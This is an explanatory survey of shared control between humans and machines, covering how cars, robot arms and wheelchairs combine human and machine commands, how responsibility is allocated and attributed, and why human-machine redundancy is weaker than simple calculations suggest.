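# Shared control between humans and machines, and how to allocate responsibility among the agents that control one system

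## What shared control is and what allocating responsibility means

In shared control, a human and at least one machine act on the same system at the same time. A common example is a car with lane-keeping assistance. The driver holds the steering wheel, while a controller tracks the lane markings through a camera and turns the same wheel with an electric motor when the car drifts. The car's direction therefore depends on both the driver and the controller. Engineers have also built shared control into surgical robots and wheelchairs that respond to their users' brain signals.

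When two agents control a car at once, allocating responsibility means deciding, before or during operation, what each must do to keep the car in its lane. If the car leaves the lane anyway, investigators, insurers and courts will want to divide responsibility for what has already happened, which is called attribution. People easily confuse allocation with attribution because English uses "responsible" for both, as in "the driver is responsible for watching the road" and "the driver was responsible for the crash."

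### Sharing, trading and supervising

Some ways of dividing the steering do not count as sharing. In traded control, all control passes from one agent to the other, as when the driver presses a button and lets go of the wheel, and the controller steers alone until it returns the wheel. Under supervisory control, the driver sets the goals (the route, perhaps the lane), monitors the controller while it steers, and intervenes when needed. In a 1978 report on undersea robots, the engineers Sheridan and Verplank distinguished sharing from trading by timing alone. People share control with a computer when both are active at once, and trade it when they take turns. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) quotes that report and traces supervisory control back to a 1967 article in which Ferrell and Sheridan described remote robots whose operators set intermediate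 goals for the machine to reach on its own.

Abbink and colleagues found researchers using "shared control" for so many different designs that they proposed a definition. It requires a human and a robot to interact at the same time in one cycle of perceiving and acting, on a task that "either the human or the robot could execute individually under ideal circumstances". A lane-departure buzzer doesn't qualify because it only helps the driver perceive and never steers. Traded control doesn't qualify because the human and robot take turns. Electronic stability control is also excluded when it reacts faster than any person could, since no driver could do that task alone.

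The exclusion of stability control is debatable. The same definition is meant to include exoskeletons, which also help people exceed their physical limits, so the boundary is less firm than its wording suggests. The definition does matter for safety, because when either party could do the task alone, each is at least a candidate to back up the other. But a driver and a stability controller also act on the same car at the same time, and someone has to divide responsibility between them too. Sheridan and Verplank's simpler criterion of simultaneous action is more useful for that purpose.

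Researchers also disagree somewhat about the level of the task at which control is shared. Human-factors researchers commonly split driving into an operational level (the continuous turning of the wheel), a tactical level (manoeuvres such as overtaking) and a strategic level (the route). Abbink and colleagues hold that a human and a robot can share control at any of these levels. In one of their examples, a wheelchair's user and its software both act on the decision to turn at the next suitable place. *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) treats shared control as cooperation at the operational level. In its example, two people carry a table while a third calls out directions. The carriers share control of the table, while the third person cooperates with them at the tactical level. If a plain wagon replaced one of the carriers, it would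 only help with the load, but a robot that sensed and avoided obstacles would share control with the remaining carrier. On this view, writers who want the term to cover spoken guidance as well should say explicitly that they are extending it.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Abbink is an author of both, and the 2019 paper ends by calling the extension to higher levels worthwhile, so the dispute is mostly about what "shared control" means without a qualifier. The choice of definition still matters in practice. On a steering wheel, the human and the machine both apply torques, which add up and which a sensor can measure. A joint decision to overtake has no such common quantity, so it needs a different arbitration rule (the rule that turns several agents' commands into the one the system carries out), and it is much harder to tell afterwards how much each party contributed.

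Real designs mix the modes. Flemisch and colleagues describe H-Mode, a scheme for cars in which the driver supplies about 80 per cent of the control under "Tight Rein" and about 20 per cent under "Loose Rein", while the machine does everything under "Secured Rein". Driver and machine share control in the Tight and Loose settings, and they trade it when they move to or from Secured Rein. Flemisch and colleagues also class supervisory control as a special form of trading, in which the supervisor watches and thinks along but does not act until taking over. Taking over is slow, and most of the delay comes from regaining a picture of the traffic rather than from moving hands and feet back to the controls. One journey can therefore involve several divisions of control, and a driver who could meet a duty with both hands on the wheel may be unable to meet it ten minutes later.

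### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Flemisch's account of how such divisions should change rests on four concepts. Ability is having the means and skill, including resources such as time, to perceive, select an adequate action and carry it out. Authority is what an agent may do. Control is the influence that actually keeps the situation within the bounds the agent aims at. Designers assign responsibility beforehand to motivate action, and other people judge it afterwards. Flemisch and colleagues hold that an agent should have authority before it exercises control.

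Engineers often use "authority" more broadly, to mean everything an agent is both permitted and able to make the system do. A steering motor that produces only a light torque has little authority in this sense, however much its designers permit it to do. The broad sense is useful for describing hardware, but Flemisch's argument depends on distinguishing permission from ability.

An agent can also have authority over how control is divided. A driver who can switch off lane-keeping has this authority, but a controller that can only suggest a change of mode does not. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements for human-robot teams from 14 standards, reports and papers. It similarly separates requirements that allocate authority during operation from those that set limits on it in the design, such as a human override.

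Flemisch demands that the four concepts be consistent. No agent should bear more responsibility than its authority covers, or hold more authority than its ability covers:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

The signs compare portions of the task, which don't have to be quantified. "Answerable for lane position on motorways" fits inside "permitted to steer on motorways", which should fit inside "able to steer on motorways". Consistency also requires that whoever had more control bears more responsibility. If that was a machine, the people and organisations behind it bear the responsibility. Flemisch allows deliberate exceptions. In one emergency design, the car takes over because the driver would react too late, but the driver keeps the right to override it because regulations at the time required this.

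The most damaging inconsistency is responsibility without authority. A carmaker might, for example, let the lane-keeping motor overpower the driver above a certain speed, but state in the manual that the driver is responsible for staying in lane. If the camera software misclassifies a strip of old road paint as the lane edge, the motor pulls the car towards the barrier. Drivers who yield are blamed for not intervening, and drivers who resist are overpowered and still blamed for the crash. This is the double bind, in which operators must answer for an outcome they cannot secure and are blamed whatever they do.

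Drivers of real cars can face a similar problem, in which they have permission to take over but not the ability. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes drivers who must agree, when they activate a self-driving mode, to take over immediately on request, although they often have too little time to do so effectively. Human operators then tend to take the blame for accidents that were not entirely in their control, which Elish (2019) calls a "moral crumple zone" because the front of a car similarly takes the force of a collision. Blaming operators in this way is unfair, and giving them a duty they cannot carry out does not make the car safer.

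### Four kinds of responsibility

Lawyers and philosophers distinguish several kinds of responsibility. Porter and colleagues, building on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, separate causal, role, legal and moral responsibility.

An agent is causally responsible for an event if it was a cause of it, even if it was not the only or main cause. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether the agent's contribution was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the event. Many things pass this test, so the driver's slack grip, the motor's pull and the worn road paint may all have been causes of one lane departure. Researchers have separately proposed numerical measures of how large a cause each was.

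Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues argue that a machine can have tasks but no legal duties, since no legal system treats it as a person, and no moral duties, since it cannot choose to act differently. They also say that a role should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the capabilities and support available, and not conflict with the agent's other duties. According to *What's my role?* (2024), roles can also fail because duties are unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. For example, a driver who shares the steering wheel with a controller may believe that the controller holds the lane in roadworks, while the engineers assumed that the driver would, and nobody told either of them.

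Legal responsibility is liability to be punished or to pay compensation. To establish negligence, the most common basis for legal responsibility in common-law countries, the claimant must show that the other party owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Moral responsibility requires that the event was the agent's own doing, meaning that the agent caused it, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame also requires that the agent fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. A driver whom the motor overpowered could not have chosen otherwise, and so should escape moral responsibility even if a court finds the driver legally responsible.

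*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) reports that the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI turns these kinds of responsibility into everyday questions. For role responsibility, the question is "Whose duty was it to do something about this?" The declaration also adds a further kind, the trustworthiness of a person or organisation. It treats responsibility as a relation, so one should always ask to whom an agent is responsible. For a lane-keeping system, the answer would include the cyclist beside the car as well as the person who bought it.

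Porter and colleagues make causation a necessary condition of both legal liability and moral responsibility, which is too strict as a general rule. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong, and *What's my role?* notes that such vicarious responsibility needs no causal contribution from the person who bears it. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) similarly notes that some moral responsibilities follow from social norms and expectations and do not always involve causation. The condition works well enough for an individual's own wrongdoing, but for companies that answer for what their staff have done, it is safer to require only that somebody's conduct caused the harm.

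Allocation assigns role responsibility, while attribution draws on causal, legal and moral responsibility. The two are connected because a court must identify a duty before it can find a breach of it. But an allocation does not settle the attribution in advance. A driver who failed to do an assigned task may have an excuse, and a manufacturer may be at fault for assigning the driver an impossible task.

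### Faults, and three properties of an allocation

A fault is a defect or lapse in one part of a system, such as a camera blinded by low sun, a stuck motor or a sleeping driver. A failure occurs when a system stops behaving as required, as when the car leaves its lane. Whether an event is called a fault or a failure depends on which system is being described, since a motor's failure is a fault in the car that contains it. Not every fault causes a failure. A system is fault-tolerant if it still behaves as required when a component or the human does not perform as it should.

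An agent's share is the part of a safety requirement that the agent must meet. An allocation of shares can have any of three properties.

- It is **sound** if the whole system is safe whenever every agent meets its share. Giving the driver the bends and the controller the straights is sound only if every stretch of road belongs to one or the other.
- It is **feasible** if every agent is able to meet its share in the situation at hand. A share that requires a driver with hands off the wheel to correct a swerve within a tenth of a second is not feasible.
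- It is **fault-tolerant** if the system stays safe even when a stated number of agents do not meet their shares. For one such lapse, the car must stay in its lane if the driver falls asleep, and also if the motor dies.

An invented example shows how soundness, feasibility and fault tolerance differ. Suppose a gust hits the car, and keeping it in lane takes a leftward torque of at least 4 newton-metres on the wheel. The driver's and motor's torques add, so shares of 1 for the driver and 3 for the motor are sound. If the motor can deliver at most 2, those shares are not feasible, but shares of 2 and 2 are if the driver can deliver 2. Neither division tolerates a fault, because if the driver lets go, only the motor's share remains. If r is the required torque, s₁ and s₂ are the shares, and a₁ and a₂ are the most each agent can contribute, then soundness requires s₁ + s₂ ≥ r, and feasibility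 requires s₁ ≤ a₁ and s₂ ≤ a₂. For the system to tolerate the loss of either agent, each share must meet the whole requirement alone, so s₁ ≥ r and s₂ ≥ r.

Fault tolerance therefore requires extra capacity. Here, the driver and motor together must be able to supply twice the torque needed to counter the gust. If both supply their full 4 newton-metres, however, they may push the car over the opposite edge of the lane. The condition also covers only agents that fail by doing nothing. A half-awake driver who pulls 2 newton-metres to the right cancels half of the motor's 4, so anyone claiming fault tolerance has to specify how agents can fail as well as how many.

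Research on collision avoidance in groups of robots makes the gap between soundness and feasibility precise. In *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, Sah and Keshavan (2026) divide each joint safety condition among the robots involved, in fractions that add up to one. If every robot meets its fraction, the inequalities add up to the full condition, so any such split is sound. The split is feasible only if each robot's motors can meet its fraction, which depends heavily on the fraction's size. Sah and Keshavan check this with a separate calculation. Equal fractions are a common choice, but they presuppose robots that manoeuvre equally well, as *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) points out. Sah and Keshavan's result also assumes that every robot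 complies, so by itself it offers no fault tolerance.

As that assumption shows, "provably safe" always means safe relative to stated assumptions. An assume-guarantee contract writes them into the share itself, by making what a component must do depend on conditions that its surroundings must meet. Other work states them as conditions of a theorem. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026) proves that a group of robots avoids collisions when one robot of each pair takes on the duty of keeping clear. The proof requires, among other things, that this robot's estimate of its neighbour's control input bound the real input along the line between them. If the neighbour exceeds the estimate, the theorem does not apply. The equivalent for lane keeping would be a proof that the car stays in its lane provided the driver never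 pulls against the motor with more than, say, 2 newton-metres. Such a proof would be useful, but a driver who has panicked or slumped over the wheel, and so most needs the guarantee, is also the least likely to meet its condition.

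## How several commands become one action

In the gust example, the arbitration rule added the two commands together. Designers often choose another rule, partly because a sum can overshoot. Some rules combine the two commands into a new one, and others select one command and discard the other. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Cimolino and Graham, 2022) classified 55 shared control systems, from video games to surgical robots, partly by this distinction. It found 42 that combine commands and 13 that select one. All eight surgical systems combine commands, while four of the nine driving systems select one.

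### Weighted averages

Linear blending takes one command from the human and one from the machine, and outputs their weighted average:

u = (1 − a)·u_human + a·u_machine

The weight a ranges from 0, where the human has full control, to 1, where the machine does. It can be constant or change over time. Because the human's weight (1 − a) and the machine's weight (a) add up to 1, the output always lies between the two commands, so when both agents make the same correction, the system applies it only once.

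Averaging works as long as every command between two safe ones is also safe. On an empty road, if the driver aims 20 centimetres left of the lane's centre and the controller aims 10 centimetres right of it, every aim between these two keeps the car in its lane. But suppose a crate lies in the middle of a wide road. The driver steers to pass 2 metres to its left (−2) and the controller steers to pass 2 metres to its right (+2). Both paths are safe, but averaging them with equal weights gives 0.5·(−2) + 0.5·2 = 0, and the car hits the crate.

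Other weights help little. If the car's centre must pass at least 1.5 metres from the crate's centre, the blended position, 4a − 2, is safe only when a is at most 0.125 or at least 0.875. Three quarters of the possible weights cause a collision, and the rest give one party at least seven eighths of the control. Trautman (2015) describes the general dilemma in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*. Similar weights can turn two safe commands into an unsafe one, a heavy machine weight overrides a safe human choice, and a heavy human weight leaves the human without help. He adds that much of the literature on shared control consists of heuristics for choosing the weight.

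### Policy blending

The best-known account of how to choose it comes from research on robot arms that people operate remotely. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) calls its method policy blending, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. The person's input U specifies where the arm should move next. The robot predicts which object the person is reaching for, plans its own next position P towards that object, and moves to (1 − α)U + αP. The machine's command is therefore based on a guess about what the person is trying to do, whereas the controller in the crate example followed its own plan. A correct guess makes a conflict between the two commands less likely, although the person and the robot may still go round an obstacle on different sides.

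Dragan and Srinivasa argue that α should depend on how confident the robot is in its prediction. One of their measures of confidence is max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is a cut-off. If D is 50 centimetres, confidence is 0 at 50 centimetres or more, 0.6 at 20 centimetres and 1 on contact.

Many older designs fit the same formula. A repulsive force field around obstacles amounts to a blend with constant α. A virtual fixture, which guides a tool along a set path, blends the person's input with its projection onto that path. A robot that takes over completely near the target also fits, with α jumping from 0 to 1. When a gripper can move and turn in six independent ways, using one weight for all six may overpower the person in some of them and give too little help in others. Designers can avoid this by setting a separate weight for each.

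Dragan and Srinivasa tested two ways of setting α with eight students, who used their own body movements to make a robot grasp the farther of two objects. In the timid mode, α rose with the robot's confidence in its prediction but levelled off below full robot control. In the aggressive mode, the robot took over once its confidence passed a threshold. The experimenters also varied the difficulty of the grasp and whether the robot's prediction was right. Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. A wrong prediction added 30.1 seconds, and the aggressive mode was 19.4 seconds slower than the timid one overall.

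Dragan and Srinivasa point out that the last figure is misleading on its own, because they had made the prediction wrong in half of the tasks. When the grasp was hard and the prediction right, every student was faster in the aggressive mode. They calculate that aggressive assistance would be more efficient overall if the robot were wrong in less than 16 per cent of cases. Eight students doing one kind of task are weak evidence for so exact a threshold. It is more credible that the benefit depends on accuracy, since the user has to fight a robot that takes over and goes for the wrong object. The journal version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), concludes that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and also on who the user is.

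They also prove that a blend leaves the user some way to move the robot, except in contrived cases, such as when the machine's command always points directly against the user's and the weight makes the two cancel. This guarantee does not cover collisions. The driver heading for the crate can escape the cancellation by steering differently, if there is time.

### Trautman's alternative

Trautman attributes the problem to the fact that a linear blend uses only one command from each party, although each may have several acceptable ones. The controller that proposes passing 2 metres to the right of the crate may have calculated that passing 2.2 metres to the left is nearly as good, but the blend doesn't take that alternative into account.

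Trautman's replacement, probabilistic shared control, considers every pairing of a route the human may intend with a route the machine could take. It scores each pairing by multiplying the probability of the human's route, a rating of the machine's route for safety and efficiency, and a measure of how well the two routes agree. The system then executes the machine's route from the highest-scoring pairing. For routes h and f, the measure of agreement is exp(−(h − f)²/2γ), so the same difference between routes reduces it more when γ is smaller.

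In a simplified version of the crate example, suppose the controller rates the right-hand route 0.6 and the left-hand one 0.4, the driver is certainly heading for −2, and γ is 1. The right-hand route is 4 metres from the driver's, so its agreement is e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003, and its score is 0.0002. The left-hand route is 0.2 metres from the driver's, so its agreement is 0.98 and its score is 0.39. The car therefore passes on the left, where the driver was already heading.

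Trautman proves that linear blending is the special case in which each party has a single option. If the human's command is h and the machine has one best route f with variance σ, the best compromise is

(h/γ + f/σ) / (1/γ + 1/σ)

A linear blend is a weighted average of the human's and the machine's commands, in which the machine's weight rises as its uncertainty falls. When either party has several options, the blend is generally no longer the best compromise, though it may still be if both favour nearly the same route.

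The theorem is narrow because it defines optimality by the same joint score that probabilistic shared control maximises. Trautman's method is therefore optimal by construction, provided that its probabilities are right. They have to be approximated, and he acknowledges that he performed no experiments. *Robot Trajectron V2*, a 2025 paper on shared control for navigation, notes that others have since applied the framework to wheelchairs. The case against averaging does not depend on this framework, because the crate example needs no probabilities.

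An obvious fix is a guard that discards any human command the machine classes as unsafe. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) describes two thought experiments about this guard. In the first, a driver who has been reading looks up, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash, and jerks the wheel. The guard ignores the jerk and the car continues safely, whereas blending the driver's command with the machine's without a guard would make the car swerve. In the second, the car has to merge into heavy traffic. The driver has made eye contact with another driver who is leaving a gap, but the controller rates no route as safe enough, so the guard rejects every attempt to merge and the car stays where it is.

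Under Trautman's own method, the car would merge, because the method keeps unlikely routes as candidates and the driver's steering raises their score. But the example assumes that the driver has judged the gap correctly. A driver who had misread the other motorist would raise the score of the same route, and a thought experiment cannot show how often the car would then follow the driver's mistake. A safety filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible, so it interferes less than a guard that discards the command, but it also depends on the machine's model of what is safe.

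### Two agents on one steering wheel

Abbink and colleagues distinguish two ways to combine steering commands. In input mixing, a computer blends the driver's command with its own. In haptic shared control, the driver and the computer both apply force to the same wheel, so a lane-keeping system can combine their commands without software to average them.

A simple model treats each agent as a spring that pulls the wheel towards a target angle. The driver has target θ_h and stiffness k_h, meaning the torque applied for each degree by which the wheel is off target, and the motor has θ_m and k_m. The wheel settles where the torques cancel:

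k_h(θ_h − θ) + k_m(θ_m − θ) = 0, so θ = (k_h·θ_h + k_m·θ_m)/(k_h + k_m)

This is linear blending again, with a = k_m/(k_h + k_m). It has the same form as Trautman's formula when the human and the machine each have a single option, with stiffness in place of certainty. Suppose the driver aims for 10 degrees left (−10), the motor is set to steer 5 degrees right (+5), and the motor's stiffness is 0.1 newton-metres per degree. The wheel's angle then depends on how stiffly the driver grips it.

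| Driver's stiffness (N·m per degree) | Motor's weight a | Wheel angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (firm grip) | 1/6 | −7.5° |
| 0.2 | 1/3 | −5° |
| 0.05 (light grip) | 2/3 | 0° |
| 0 (hands off) | 1 | +5° |

In this model, an agent's stiffness therefore determines its authority over the wheel. The model's weakness is that, like any average, it can produce a direction neither agent chose. With a light grip, the wheel points straight ahead, even if there is a crate in the way.

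This improves on input mixing because drivers can immediately change the weight themselves by tightening their grip, and can feel when something is pulling the other way. At −5 degrees in the table, the driver and motor each apply 1 newton-metre against the other. Abbink and colleagues generalize this into a design principle that each agent should directly perceive how the other is shaping its intent, without waiting for the car's movement to reveal it. They add that when the two conflict, the human should have the time and ability to influence what the robot does.

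A real motor stops behaving like a spring once it reaches its maximum torque. If the motor in this example can deliver only 1 newton-metre, a driver with a firm grip moves the wheel to −8 degrees instead of −7.5, and tightening the grip further meets no extra resistance. Limiting the motor's torque is therefore a simpler way to guarantee that drivers can always override it than adjusting its stiffness. The model also leaves out the wheel's inertia and the force with which the tyres straighten themselves, so it describes only where the wheel comes to rest, not how it gets there.

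The controller cannot determine the driver's target angle from a single measurement of the steering wheel. If the wheel is at −5 degrees and the driver applies 1 newton-metre to the left, the driver could be aiming for −10 degrees with a stiffness of 0.2 newton-metres per degree, −6 degrees with a stiffness of 1, or −15 degrees with a stiffness of 0.1. The controller therefore cannot distinguish a driver who insists on a small correction from one who is casually starting a large one. To respond differently to the two, it needs evidence from the driver's earlier behaviour or from the road.

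Abbink and colleagues hope that sharing control continuously will avoid many known problems of traded control, such as operators losing track of what is happening. They concede that solid evidence for this is lacking, because researchers, themselves included, have usually compared shared control with manual control instead of traded control.

### Inferring what the human wants

Policy blending already relies on a guess about the human's goal. Dragan and Srinivasa compared two ways of making it. The simplest picks the object nearest to the hand's current position. A better one uses the path so far and asks how large a detour it would be if the person were heading for each object:

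P(G | path) ∝ P(G)·exp(−(cost so far + cheapest cost from here to G − cheapest cost from the start to G))

For example, suppose the cost function is distance and a hand has travelled 6 units. The bottle is 4 units away and was 7 from the start, so going there by this route is a detour of 6 + 4 − 7 = 3. The glass is 6 units away and was 11 from the start, so the detour is 6 + 6 − 11 = 1. If both targets were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities are now proportional to e⁻³ and e⁻¹, or about 12 per cent for the bottle and 88 per cent for the glass, whereas the nearest-object rule would have chosen the bottle.

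On the eight students' recorded movements, the method with memory identified the right object for a significantly larger part of each movement. The comparison favoured this method because the target was always the farther object, but Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that it would still have done better after a correction for this. When two objects lie roughly in line with the start, a slight deviation from the line biases the method towards the farther one. It also assumes that people take short paths, but some students moved one joint at a time. *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee, 2013) adds that people can move in ways that make their goal clearer, but that differences between their bodies and the robot's make this harder.

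Assistance can also degrade the user input it depends on. The students moved less precisely in the aggressive mode, which made their goals harder to predict. But when the robot headed for the wrong object, they quickly pushed against it, and the conflict between their input and the robot's motion was easy to detect.

Predicting one goal and then blending also wastes time, because a cautious robot barely helps until it is confident. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015), the robot instead chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals the user might have. Suppose a bottle stands ahead on the left and a glass ahead on the right. Moving forward has a total cost of 6 whichever the person wants. Moving left has a cost of 5 for the bottle and 9 for the glass, and moving right has the reverse. At even odds, forward averages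 6 and either side averages 7, so the robot can help move the hand forward before it knows the goal. Moving left is better only when the bottle's probability exceeds 0.75.

This method averages costs instead of commands, so it avoids the crate problem if the machine knows about the crate, because driving into it has a high cost whichever side the driver prefers. Computing the best action exactly is intractable because the robot would have to allow for everything it might later learn about the goal. Hindsight optimization approximates the best action by planning as if the goal will become known after the next step. As a result, the robot never makes a move just to find out what the person wants, although Dragan and Srinivasa had suggested such moves as a way to improve prediction.

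In a user study, people finished tasks faster and with less input under this method than under predict-then-blend. But their ratings were mixed, and they described a trade-off between speed and keeping control. Fast completion is therefore a poor measure of whether people have the authority they want, and would be an even worse measure of whether they could correct the robot.

All these methods choose among goals that the robot already knows. If the person wants something else, the robot keeps helping with the wrong task. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* describes a robot that checks whether any known goal explains the person's input well. If none does, the robot returns control, infers the new goal from a few of the person's demonstrations, and adds it to its list. The person has no assistance in the meantime, which may be acceptable for a robot arm at a table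 but could be dangerous for a driver who had come to rely on it.

A robot can also try to change what the person does. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that models how readily a person adapts and uses the model to guide them towards a more effective strategy, sometimes against their preference, while trying to keep their trust. The robot then influences the goal as well as the movement, so it is harder to treat the person's later commands as an independent choice.

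Newer work has kept much of this structure. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) divides shared control into estimating intent, planning and blending. It describes coordination with users who might do several different things as the main difficulty in planning, a problem Trautman identified a decade earlier.

### Switching, and conflicts over who has control

Switching avoids averaging because a is either 0 or 1 at any moment, so the car passes the crate on the left or on the right. It can still fail by picking the wrong agent or by changing agents at the wrong moment. For example, if grabbing the wheel always gives the driver full control, Trautman's startled driver crashes the car.

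The project Behavior Circuits replaces the single switch with explicit priority rules for a small remote-controlled robot. The robot follows turn commands from the human or a steering aid, unless the collision-avoidance system commands a turn, which takes precedence. It drives forward only if both the human and the collision-avoidance system command it to, so either can stop it.

According to the project's page, these rules prevent collisions whatever happens. But the test course includes a large spool whose wide rims the robot's laser scanner misses, because it detects only the narrow core. The collision-avoidance system will not brake for the rims, so the human has to stop or steer away in time. Five people drove the course with a joystick that the experimenters had deliberately made slow and jittery, and the page reports that the rules improved their driving. It also claims that people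 can predict the robot's response to their commands more easily than with other methods.

Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010), in *Authority sharing in human-robot systems*, studied what happens when people do not know that control has switched. They had 14 people search for targets with a ground robot. While each person was steering manually to identify a target, the experimenters simulated a failing battery, and the robot started to return to base. On the screen, the battery icon turned orange, the control mode blinked and changed from "manual" to "supervised", and the words "Return to base" appeared.

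Ten of the 14 kept trying to identify the target, nine of them for the full 50 seconds that the longest conflicts lasted. Eye tracking showed that three people looked at none of the alarms. The four who understood the conflict had all looked at the battery icon and at least one other alarm. Two people who saw the new mode and "Return to base" but not the battery icon did not understand the conflict. The sample is small, but the results suggest that announcing a change of control is less useful than giving the reason for it. The robot did no better than the humans, since it continued to base without accounting for the conflict.

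Mercier and colleagues designed software to detect such conflicts. It represents the current plan as a dependence graph, whose nodes are resources and whose arrows mean "needs". Resources include physical things, such as the battery and steering wheel, as well as tasks, goals and constraints. For instance, reaching a waypoint needs the robot's navigation task, which needs energy, a known position, the steering wheel and a safe distance from obstacles. If one of these is lost, the graph shows everything that depends on it.

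For each resource, the software also records which of three increasing degrees of authority one agent has relative to another. An agent with access may use the resource when it is free. An agent with preemption may take it from the other agent. An agent with a control guarantee, once it has the resource, cannot lose it to the other. If both agents have only access, each must wait for the other to finish. If both can preempt, they can take the resource from each other indefinitely, which Mercier and colleagues describe as inefficient or even dangerous.

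A preemption conflict occurs when two agents are using a resource that only one may use, as when the operator moves the joystick while the robot's navigation task is steering. A destruction conflict occurs when a resource that a task is using no longer exists, such as energy when the battery fails. To resolve a conflict, the software first looks for a new plan that leaves every agent's authority unchanged. If there is none, it may change the authority. For example, when an operator steers too close to an obstacle, the software can let the robot steer temporarily to restore a safe distance. As a last resort, the software gives up one of the goals.

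In a second experiment, with 12 people, the software responded to the battery conflict by removing the camera view the operator was concentrating on and showing "Battery failure, robot returning to base" for four seconds. Ten people gave control back immediately. The other two understood the message but thought the robot had enough charge to stay longer. This is good evidence that an unmissable explanation works, but weaker evidence for the dependence graph, since a simple low-battery rule could have triggered the same message.

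The graph does not transfer directly to haptic shared control either. It allows only one agent to use the steering wheel at a time, so ordinary lane keeping, in which the driver and motor both act on the wheel, would count as a permanent conflict. A version for shared steering would have to define how much opposing torque, for how long, counts as a conflict.

### Tracing the executed command

When control switches between agents, each command comes from only one of them, so after a crash an investigator can use a log of commands and switches to identify which agent issued the command that caused it. The log also has to record what triggered each switch and how the machine announced it, because an investigator could not tell from the commands alone that the operator had missed a change of mode.

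Blending can produce a command that no agent proposed. Abbink and colleagues make the general point that the joint action can differ from what either agent would have generated alone. A record of only the final command is of little use, because "straight ahead" may be the average of two opposite swerves or the result of both agents failing to see the crate. If the log contains both inputs and the weight at every moment, an investigator can reconstruct the calculation. Even so, each agent's command in the crate example would have avoided the collision if carried out alone, which is a defence for both agents but not for the designers who chose to average the commands.

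Haptic control leaves a less complete record, because sensors measure the torque the driver applied, not the angle they were aiming for. For methods that infer goals, an investigator needs a record of the probability the machine assigned to each goal at the time, and the human's inputs may have been reactions to the robot's earlier movements. Probabilistic shared control at least executes a route that the machine considered as a whole, and Trautman argues that its decisions are easier to explain to the operator than those of a blend or a switch. An investigator would still need the stored probabilities to check an explanation.

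Asking the operator may not fill these gaps. In the aggressive mode, some of Dragan and Srinivasa's students followed the robot's motion without realising they were no longer in control, because the robot was doing what they had intended. Cimolino and Graham describe a device that electrically stimulates a person's forearm so that the hand closes in time to catch a falling ruler. Its designers delay the stimulation slightly, because people are more likely to feel they made the catch themselves if they see the ruler falling first.

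## Whether human and machine cover each other's faults

People often justify shared control by arguing that the human and the machine will each catch what the other misses. Engineers call this redundancy. It looks very effective in a simple calculation, and it makes the system fault-tolerant if it works.

### The redundancy calculation

Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and an attentive driver misses 1 in 100. If their misses are independent, meaning that the driver is no more likely to miss a hazard when the machine has missed it, both miss the same hazard in 0.001 × 0.01 of cases, or 1 in 100,000. Together they miss a hundredth as many hazards as the machine alone and a thousandth as many as the driver alone.

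If the misses are not independent, the second factor has to be the driver's miss rate for the hazards that the machine misses:

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(driver misses, given that the machine misses)

A driver who has come to rely on the machine might miss 30 per cent of these hazards. The joint rate is then 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003, or 30 in 100,000, which is 30 times higher than under independence. This is about a third of the machine's own rate, so the driver still makes the car safer, but anyone who approved the car based on the first figure badly underestimated the risk.

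Measuring drivers' general attentiveness would not reveal the problem, because the machine misses so few hazards that failing to notice 30 per cent of them adds only 0.03 percentage points to the driver's overall miss rate. Improving the machine may also help less than expected. If a machine that is ten times better misses only 1 hazard in 10,000, but its reliability leads the driver to miss 60 per cent of those, the joint miss rate falls only fivefold, to 6 in 100,000.

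The calculation also assumes that the car avoids a hazard whenever either agent notices it. When the two share a steering wheel, the agent that notices a hazard must still steer around it, possibly while the other steers straight ahead. A second agent can also cause collisions that a driver or machine acting alone would have avoided.

### Why the misses are not independent

Some conditions make a hazard hard for both the driver and the machine to see. For example, low sun can blind the driver and the camera at once, a common-cause fault. Because of such conditions, the two would miss some of the same hazards even if the driver never relied on the machine.

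The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation" that automating a task can expand the operator's problems instead of removing them. *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) applies her argument to driving. Drivers who rely on a machine and only monitor it have to stay vigilant, which people do poorly. When they have to take over unexpectedly, they need to work out what is happening as well as steer, a skill that is hard to develop and maintain while the machine does the driving.

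George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, attribute the loss of vigilance to having too little to do. They add that automation tends to weaken people's sense that they are causing the car's movements, and that people without this sense are less likely to accept responsibility for the outcome. Most driving automation on sale steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise continuously, so it relies on attention it tends to reduce.

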